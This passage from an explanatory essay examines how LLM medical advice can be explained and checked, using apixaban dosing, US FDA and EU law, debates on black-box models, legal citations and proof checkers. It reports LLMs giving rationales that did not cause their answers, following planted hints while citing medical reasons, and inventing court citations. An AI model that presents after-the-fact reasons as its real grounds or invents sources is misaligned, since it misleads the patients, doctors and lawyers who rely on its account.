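But patients can check facts about themselves. Suppose an 84-year-old takes 2.5 mg of apixaban and asks a chatbot whether this is too little, because a neighbour takes 5 mg. The chatbot has the patient's age but not their weight or creatinine. If it replies that the lower dose is normal at 84, it will wrongly reassure a patient who weighs 72 kg, has a normal creatinine and should therefore be taking 5 mg.

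A better reply would explain that the lower dose normally requires meeting two of three criteria, and ask for the patient's weight and latest kidney result. It would also tell the patient to keep taking the prescribed dose until a doctor or pharmacist has reviewed it. The patient can notice that one of the facts is missing or wrong without knowing any pharmacology.

In this case, the most useful statement of uncertainty is "I can't tell without your kidney result". A percentage would be harder to use, even if the model were well calibrated. A chatbot's 90% confidence that a mole is harmless sounds reassuring, but a 10% chance of melanoma is a good reason to see a doctor. The patient needs to know what the other possibilities are and how serious they would be.

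Developers who want a friendlier chatbot may train it to score better on tone, which could make it admit uncertainty less often. Barone and colleagues used software to classify the tone of each answer, and it labelled 82% of Claude's own answers to the website questions "very negative". They attribute this to the model's cautious wording rather than to harsh content.

Warning signs can protect the patient even if the model's main answer is wrong. A chatbot may blame a patient's tiredness on poor sleep when the real cause is slow bleeding from apixaban. If it adds that anyone on this drug who has black stools should get medical help immediately, the patient can still act in time. The signs have to be specific, because ending every answer with "see a doctor" doesn't help patients decide when a visit is urgent.

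For less urgent problems, the chatbot can help the patient prepare for an appointment. Columbia DBMI suggests that patients arrive with what they have noticed and learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. The patient with the neighbour on 5 mg could bring a list of all current medicines and three questions: "Which of the criteria for the lower dose do I meet?", "When did you last check my kidneys?" and "What would make you change the dose?" The doctor can answer these from the record and the label, and might discover that the dose is wrong.

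## What kind of explanation does the law require?

When a patient asks a doctor why a model recommended a particular dose, the law doesn't always require anyone to explain the model's role. US rules mostly concern what developers show to health professionals, while EU law also gives some rights to people affected by a decision.

### The US test for software that advises doctors

US law treats much medical software as a medical device, so the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, interprets the four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

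1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

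A tool that recommends an apixaban dose from the patient's age, weight and latest creatinine could meet the first three criteria. A single laboratory result counts as medical information, and the FDA's examples include software that recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label. The tool would fail the first criterion if it also analysed the patient's ECG to detect atrial fibrillation, but it could use a doctor's written report of the ECG. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of these products.

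A developer whose tool fails the fourth criterion can still apply to sell it as a device. The criterion is therefore a condition for avoiding regulation, and it does not give doctors or patients a right to demand an explanation.

### What the doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends providing four kinds of information. Developers may use another approach if it also makes independent review possible.

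| What the FDA recommends showing | What this could mean for an apixaban tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Routine dosing for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, for use by doctors and pharmacists |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Age, weight and creatinine, with a limit on how old the measurements can be |
| How the developer built and validated the software, in plain language | The general method, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies, including any groups for which performance is poor or unknown |
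| Facts about this patient, and what is unknown | How the patient's values match the label's criteria, and a warning if the weight is missing |

The software should also identify its sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. The FDA suggests putting the most important information first and making further detail available to avoid overloading the reader, much like the layered explanations that Dutch clinicians favoured.

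Most of what the law requires is justification or general information about the system. In one of the FDA's approved examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, describes how the patient's details match the guideline criteria and notes any missing data. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind its ranking or identify which studies best match the patient.

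The FDA comes closer to requiring a causal explanation in another failing example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced its suggestions. But the FDA doesn't specify how a developer should identify those variables. If an LLM listed them itself, the list could be as unfaithful as any other written rationale.

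### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. The National Law Review reports that the revision removed most of this language and made time pressure a factor in the fourth criterion instead. The article describes a remaining reference under the third criterion as a possible oversight, and the FDA deleted a reference of this kind in a minor correction on 29 January.

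The result will often be the same, because the FDA still considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. A professional in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. In the FDA's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt, but software that detects likely digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device.

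The criterion depends on the tool's intended use, not on how much time a particular doctor has. A tool for routine prescriptions could therefore be exempt even if a doctor on a busy ward spends ten seconds on each answer. This is a weakness, because time pressure made pathologists rely more on AI estimates.

The other main change is that the FDA now more explicitly permits tools that offer a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This makes sense for apixaban, because a tool shouldn't have to list a wrong dose just to give the doctor a choice.

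### Could an LLM with citations pass?

Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) points out that using AI does not by itself make software a device, and that generative models face the same test as other software. A narrow apixaban tool would probably have a good chance of passing. It could quote the label's rule, list the three facts with their dates and report its error rate on similar patients, so that a doctor could easily check the dose.

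An open-ended medical chatbot would have more difficulty because its developer would need to describe suitable data and validation results for questions about almost any disease. Doctors could also ask it about emergencies, and it is unclear whether a notice telling them not to would be enough.

Where the answer came from may also matter legally. The FDA's policy on single recommendations doesn't cover software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Abbas and colleagues found that an LLM can answer from its training and then attach a citation. A developer could argue that the cited guideline is the basis for the recommendation because it supports the diagnosis, and a regulator could reply that the model never used it. The guidance doesn't settle this, so the difference between what caused an answer and what justifies it might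 have legal consequences.

Even when software lets users review the basis for an answer, they may still miss errors. The physicians in the CORA study could read the cited passages, but these sometimes made wrong answers more convincing. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. For an LLM, a useful test would include wrong answers with convincing citations.

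### Doctors remain responsible

US state medical boards license and discipline physicians. Their national federation, the FSMB, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. It holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. A physician who follows a model's advice should be ready to give a rationale. Following the advice without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the advice should document the reason.

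The Federation of State Medical Boards does not want boards to ban tools whose workings are too complex for people to understand. It accepts that physicians may be unable to explain step by step how such a tool reached a recommendation. But it says they should still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached it, and explain why following or ignoring the recommendation met the standard of care.

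A doctor can realistically explain why a 2.5 mg dose meets the standard of care by citing the label and the patient's record. Explaining how an LLM arrived at that dose is much harder. The doctor might suggest that the model applied the two-of-three rule, but this would be a guess, and a plausible guess could hide the fact that the model used age alone. It would be more honest to describe what information the model received and how the doctor checked its answer.

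### The right to an explanation in EU privacy law

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), software alone generally may not make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions based on health data face further restrictions.

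Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and disclosed a score indicating very good credit. This explanation was easy to understand, but the score contradicted the finding that CK's credit standing was insufficient.

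An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's assessment, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires the controller to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must give an explanation even when the system is complex.

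The law requires a causal explanation in ordinary language. The explanation must be faithful to what the controller actually did, and a person without technical training must be able to understand it. Good reasons for the decision are not enough if they played no part in it.

The Court also suggested that a counterfactual, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough for profiling of this kind. If software alone had set the dose for the 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg, the hospital could explain that a weight of 65 kg and a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL would have led to the full dose. It should confirm this by rerunning the model with those values, because LLMs are poor at predicting what would change their answers.

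Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. If the controller thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. An authority could therefore examine details that a patient couldn't use or might not be allowed to see.

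The controller must explain the principles the system applied, but with an LLM, even the developer may not know them. Repeated tests with different inputs could give a reasonable approximation of these principles. Alternatively, the LLM could extract the age, weight and creatinine from the record, and an ordinary program could apply the dosing rule. The hospital would then know which rule determined the dose, but it would still need to check the extracted values.

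### When a doctor signs the decision

In most hospitals, a doctor reviews the model's advice, so the decision is not based solely on automated processing. But an organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the CJEU's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

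By analogy with the SCHUFA case, a hospital might have to explain the doses a model recommended if its doctors approved nearly all of them without checking. This is uncertain because SCHUFA was about contracts, not treatment. If the doctor makes a genuine decision, the patient probably has no right under these articles to an explanation of the model's logic, even if the model influenced the decision.

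### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places further duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market. Deployers, such as hospitals, use them. The duties to explain apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product listed in Annex I or has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit assessment.

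Medical devices fall under Annex I. According to the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), AI in devices of class IIa or above can be high-risk under this annex. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption are not high-risk under this annex.

Article 13, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, any technical features that help to explain its output and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. This is mainly general information about the system, and the article doesn't clearly require a separate explanation of every answer.

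Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. A doctor could exercise this oversight of an apixaban dose by comparing it with the label, without knowing how the model computed it.

### Does the right to an explanation cover medical devices?

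Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer of the AI system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the decision based on a system's output.

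But the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. AI in a medical device is normally high-risk under Annex I, so being a medical device is not enough to bring it under Article 86. An apixaban dosing tool would therefore not be covered.

Annex III includes a few healthcare uses, such as emergency patient triage and assessing eligibility for public healthcare services. A triage system could also be a medical device, and the amended AI Act expressly provides for systems that fall under both Annex I and Annex III. If such a system ranked a patient as less urgent, the patient could rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86, unless another EU law already provided the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR right takes priority where it applies.

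### The new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices.

Even then, these duties will not apply to many devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 where the rules for medical devices offer equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

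The amending regulation didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so it still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use the Article 86 right yet. The person affected could reply that legislators postponed other articles by name and left this one alone. The wording doesn't clearly resolve the dispute.

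### Who owes what to whom

| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they must provide | Main kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Developer seeking the exemption | Health professional | Sources, inputs, validation, and how the recommendation fits the patient | Justification and general information |
| FSMB guidance | Physician | State medical board | A rationale for following or rejecting the advice | Justification, with a rough causal interpretation |
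| GDPR Article 15 | Controller | Person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied | Causal explanation |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions and help with interpreting the output | General information |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system | A design that lets them understand its limits and override it | General information |
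| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Elements of both causal explanation and justification |

Suppose a hospital in Vienna uses an LLM to suggest apixaban doses, and a doctor carefully reviews each one. The patient probably can't demand an explanation of the model's role under the GDPR, because the decision isn't fully automated, or under the AI Act, because dosing isn't a use listed in Annex III. The doctor still has to explain the treatment to obtain informed consent.

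The patient can also get a copy of their data under the GDPR's general right of access, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. The copy wouldn't explain how the model arrived at 2.5 mg, but it could show that the creatinine result in the record was from last spring.

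## Is proof that a model works enough without an explanation?

The law often lets hospitals use a model's advice without explaining how the model reached it, but whether they should is disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They describe a dispute between reliabilists, who follow the philosopher Alex London in putting accuracy above explainability, and principlists, who follow Luciano Floridi in wanting to add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics. Most of the debate concerns programs that output a label or a risk, so its arguments need testing again for LLMs.

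### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better. Reliabilists want to judge AI by the same kind of evidence. They argue that if a good trial shows that patients do better with a model's advice, it would harm patients to withhold the model because nobody can explain it.

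Medicine has also had convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic surgery.

This history is a good reason never to accept an explanation in place of a test, but it doesn't show that an explanation adds nothing once the tests are done. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to recognise when a machine goes wrong, and a complex AI tool may be more like a radiography machine than a pill. They add that an unknown mechanism is a gap in medical knowledge that researchers should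 try to close.

Another difference is that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*). A patient who takes apixaban gets the same molecule that researchers compared with warfarin in a trial of 18,201 people, but a vendor can replace the LLM in a product overnight and keep the product's name.

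### Reliability as a reason to believe

The most detailed defence of the reliabilist position comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method nobody can follow. On their account, medical staff are justified in believing its output if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four things can show that it does:

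- **Verification and validation:** its results agree with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness:** its results reflect the problem and are not an accident of how someone built the model.
- **Track record:** similar systems have succeeded or failed in ways that people can learn from.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists have judged the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software only moves the problem from the model to the software. If a program draws a heat map to explain a skin cancer classifier, the user needs a reason to believe that the heat map describes the classifier correctly, and the program may be as hard to understand as the classifier. Explaining that program with a third one would raise the same question.

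The argument succeeds against anyone who wants explanations to replace testing. But researchers can test an explanation method too, for example by removing the facts it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. A method that repeatedly passes such tests would deserve some trust by Durán and Jongsma's own standard. They also suggest counting transparency as a further sign of reliability, though Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma call transparency unnecessary in one place and necessary in another.

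Durán and Jongsma claim only that a system's reliability can justify believing its output. A reliable system may predict that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction doesn't show which choice is better, so doctors still have to weigh the risks. In their *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma likewise treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

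Véliz and colleagues doubt that facts and values can be separated so cleanly. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in assumption about how much suffering a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can see it. Durán and Jongsma want the system to list several treatments with their risks so that the patient can choose. This helps, but the order of the list can still depend on a hidden trade-off between survival and side effects.

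### Explanations that reassure without informing

Some reliabilists go further and argue that explanations can do harm. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from explainable ones. An interpretable model makes its predictions by a rule that people can read, such as a short decision tree. An explainable model is a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. The second model must sometimes fail to match the black box, because otherwise a hospital could use the simpler model alone. A user who thinks the simpler model shows how the black box works gains what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

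They also expect that requiring explanations would push developers towards models simple enough to imitate, which could reduce accuracy in fields such as image analysis. They would rather regulators required more clinical trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in the same year. They consider current explanation methods unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients and recommend rigorous validation on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere.

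Blackman and Veerapen support the point about accuracy with a mathematical argument. If E is the set of explainable algorithms and A the set of all algorithms, E is part of A, so

best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in A

This is true, but the gap in accuracy may be zero, and hospitals choose among existing products rather than all possible algorithms. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that was as accurate as the best machine-learning methods of its time.

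Cinà and colleagues also think the value of an explanation depends on the data. A highlighted kidney on a scan doesn't show whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place, but a blood glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it should matter. They call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, because developers can use an explanation to discard an implausible model before paying for a trial.

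An LLM's written reasons have clear meanings, which makes them easier to check than a heat map. It also makes them more likely to give readers a false sense of understanding, because they read like a colleague's reasons whether or not they caused the answer.

### The patient whom the average does not fit

High average accuracy can hide a group of patients for whom a model is always wrong. Suppose a hospital tests an apixaban tool on 1,000 patients and it gives 950 of them (95%) the right dose. The hospital doesn't know that the tool uses only age to choose the dose. The 40 patients aged 80 or over who meet no other criterion for a reduced dose all receive half of what they need, and the ten younger patients with both a low weight and a raised creatinine all receive twice what they should.

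A reliabilist would reply that the hospital should measure accuracy for each group. That would expose the fault only if someone thought of the right groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 possible groups, more than the number of patients in the test. With an explanation that points to age, the hospital would know to compare accuracy across age groups.

Researchers have found such shortcuts in real models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Other models detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays partly from the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Tests at other hospitals might well have revealed that these models were unreliable there, but the explanations also showed why, which a developer needs to know to repair the models.

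Another well-known case is harder for the reliabilists. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. It was right, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger, and more testing on past records would only have confirmed the prediction.

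Reliabilists answer that each use needs its own validation, and that a model validated for predicting deaths isn't validated for deciding who needs care. They are right, but someone has to notice that the two uses differ. In this case, seeing how the model used asthma in its predictions was an easy and safe way to notice.

### Contesting a decision and answering for it

Principlists also want reasons for the sake of patients and doctors. Without reasons, a patient may not know what to contest, and a doctor may have to answer for advice they can't assess. Abgrall and colleagues warn of a new paternalism in which everyone assumes the computer knows best.

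Even Babic and colleagues make an exception when care has to be rationed. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used AI to decide who gets one, Babic and colleagues would choose an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, so that everyone knows the rule in advance. A patient who is refused a machine needs to know that the procedure was fair, and the model's accuracy can't show that.

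Blackman and Veerapen conclude that a doctor's involvement is enough in ordinary care, and that the case against black boxes is compelling only when software decides alone. On informed consent, they argue that a doctor who has other information about the patient can explain the treatment without the model's reasons, while a doctor who has only the model couldn't judge its reasons anyway.

This leaves out a common case, in which a doctor could not have found the answer alone but can check it. A model may suggest a rare disease the doctor had not thought of and name three findings that fit. The doctor can then look up the disease and examine the patient for a fourth finding. Without the three findings, the doctor would have only the disease's name and the model's accuracy figure.

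Blackman and Veerapen also compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. This comparison goes too far, because weak evidence is a different problem from missing reasons. The experts behind a guideline can publish their reasons, and other doctors can dispute them.

Their conclusion also depends on the doctor really making the decision. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that human oversight often shrinks to a quick approval because of time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a simulation in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. Weak oversight is a problem for the principlists too, because in the experiments on medical decisions, written reasons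 sometimes made people more willing to follow wrong advice. Adding an explanation may therefore not restore the missing oversight.

### Can a hospital validate an LLM like a drug?

The reliabilist position requires good tests, and LLMs make these expensive. Suppose a tool makes no errors in n independent test cases. The highest error rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by

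(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that fewer than one dose in 1,000 is wrong, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without an error. This is easy for apixaban, because a program can generate test patients and calculate the right doses. But a general-purpose LLM answers questions about thousands of drugs and diseases. Testing just 100 kinds of question to the same standard would take 300,000 cases, and experts would have to agree on the right answer to many of them.

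The four signs of reliability are all harder to establish for such a model.

| Sign of reliability | Tool that only doses apixaban | General-purpose LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Compare its doses with the label, then its patients' outcomes with usual care | Each kind of question needs its own test, and many have no single right answer |
| Robustness | Rewording the request should never change the dose | Even rewording an exam question can change the answer |
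| Track record | The hospital can count errors over several years | Past results may not apply after an update |
| Expert knowledge | A pharmacist can judge the rule and a sample of doses | No single expert can judge all the topics |

The best response is to validate an LLM for a few defined tasks and restrict it to those. A hospital could do this for common drug doses. But people like chatbots because they can ask them anything, and when a question falls outside the tested range, the doctor needs to be able to check the individual answer.

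LLMs are hard to test, and explaining them is no easier. The difficulty of testing is therefore a reason to favor checkable answers and narrower uses, but only a weak reason to rely on explanations of the model's computation.

### Are doctors' own reasons any better?

Demanding explanations of a model's output can look like a double standard. Abgrall and colleagues note that intuition or unconscious bias often guides specialists when they decide whom to admit to intensive care, and that nobody expects them to explain those decisions fully.

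Psychologists have long known that people's stated reasons can miss the real cause. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. LLMs did much the same when they followed a planted hint and gave medical reasons for the answer. A doctor who prescribes 2.5 mg and cites all three criteria may likewise have thought only of the patient's age.

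It would therefore be unfair to reject LLMs because their reasons may come after the fact. But a doctor's reasons are useful even if they aren't what caused the decision. A doctor who cites the two-of-three rule accepts it as a standard. If that doctor then halves the next patient's dose on age alone, a colleague can object, and the doctor can learn from the objection. An LLM that states the rule in one conversation may break it in the next, and correcting it usually doesn't change what it tells other users.

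A doctor who gets a clinical rule wrong endangers their own patients, but a model with the same fault can repeat it in every hospital that uses it. This justifies stricter testing for the model than for one doctor, but stricter demands for explanation only where explanations reveal faults that tests would miss.

### Lawyers can read the case

In law, a reader can check a model's sources without knowing anything about the model. In 2023, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers had looked for the decisions and couldn't find them, and the reason ChatGPT invented them didn't matter to the court.

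Legal publishers then sold research tools that search real databases before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools and found that those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. These figures describe 2024 products and are now out of date. As with medical citations, a lawyer has to read the case as well as confirm that it exists.

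Reading the case may not be enough either. A reader of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 US Supreme Court decision, will find that states may not place an "undue burden" on access to abortion, but the Court overruled that decision in 2022. Lawyers use databases that list later rulings to check whether a case has been overruled, but they also need to know whether other cases reach the opposite conclusion, which takes further research.

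Ashoo describes a similar increase in the effort needed to check medical answers. Confirming that a source exists and contains the claim is easy. Checking that the model has interpreted the source correctly takes longer, and checking that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient may take as long as answering the question without AI.

Law has an advantage over medicine here, because a legal argument has to persuade a judge by its reasons. The lawyer must therefore understand and defend it, even if a model wrote it. If the cases it cites are real, current and fairly described, the argument is as good as if a person had thought of it.

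### Mathematicians can have a computer check the proof

The strongest checks exist in mathematics. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem is true as written. It doesn't matter whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof, or whether the LLM found it by insight, chance or copying.

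People still have to check that the theorem as written is the one they meant. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives less than zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this could translate a hard conjecture into a different, much easier statement. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so there is less to check.

A similar program could confirm that 2.5 mg follows from the label's rule and the patient's record, but not that the scales were accurate.

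| Output | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in Lean | Run the checker and read the theorem's statement | A statement that doesn't mean what people think |
| Apixaban dose | Compare the record with the label | A wrong weight or an outdated creatinine |
| Legal citation | Read the case and look up later rulings | Contrary cases that nobody cited |
| Diagnosis of a rare disease | Do more tests, or wait | Another disease that nobody considered |

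A causal explanation would be most useful in the case of the rare disease, because the doctor may have to act before the check is complete, and evidence that the model relied on an irrelevant detail would be a reason to hesitate. In the case of the proof, it would not make us any more certain that the theorem is true.

### Correct proofs and the wish to understand

Mathematicians are nevertheless dissatisfied. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that LLMs can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

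According to the summary in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the declaration argues that in the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

A simple example illustrates the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and seeing why. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One proof, by induction, checks that the formula holds for n = 1 and that it keeps holding each time n grows by one:

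n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

This proof is valid, but it doesn't show where the formula came from. Another way to prove it is to write the numbers forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. A computer can verify both proofs, but most people learn more from the second.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI system's proofs may likewise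 take "a village of mathematicians".

So the two sides mainly disagree about whether people will take the time to extract ideas from AI-generated proofs, and it is too early to know. The medallists' worry about speed is reasonable, because a company that wants a high score has little reason to wait for the simplified version.

Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, which is different from having a causal explanation of the model's output. A perfect trace of the computation could show why an LLM wrote a certain line without showing why the theorem is true. The medical equivalent of mathematicians' understanding is knowing that apixaban prevents clots by blocking a protein called factor Xa. A patient can benefit from the right dose even if nobody involved remembers this, so a correct answer achieves more of what medicine is for than a correct proof does in mathematics. But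 doctors still need to know how a drug works to recognise when a rule no longer suits a patient, and they can't learn that from a record of correct doses.
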